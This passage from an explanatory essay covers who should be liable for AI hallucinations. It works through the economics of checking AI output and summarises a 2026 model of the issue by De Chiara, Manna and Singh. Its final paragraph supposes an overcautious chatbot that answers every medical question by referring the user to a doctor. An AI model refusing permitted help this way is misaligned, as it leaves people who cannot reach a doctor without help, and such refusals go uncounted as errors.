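0.01 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $120

so it is worth doing. If the developer pays, and an error costs her only $2,000 in lost reputation, checking saves her $12 and she will probably skip it. But a developer that never pays has less reason to make the system accurate.

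In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) study this trade-off in a more detailed mathematical model. They conclude that making the professional liable can be desirable only if liability leads her to check. Once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary, they favour making the developer liable. Before then, greater accuracy can make outcomes worse, because people may stop checking while it is still worthwhile. The model includes no data on how lawyers or doctors behave, and it assumes that a court can identify the harm and assign it to someone.

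Developers can become defensive too. One that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot answer every medical question by telling the user to see a doctor. That would have protected the woman taking methotrexate, provided she could get an appointment. Someone who cannot afford a doctor would get no help, and if he became seriously ill, probably nobody would report the chatbot's refusal as an error.
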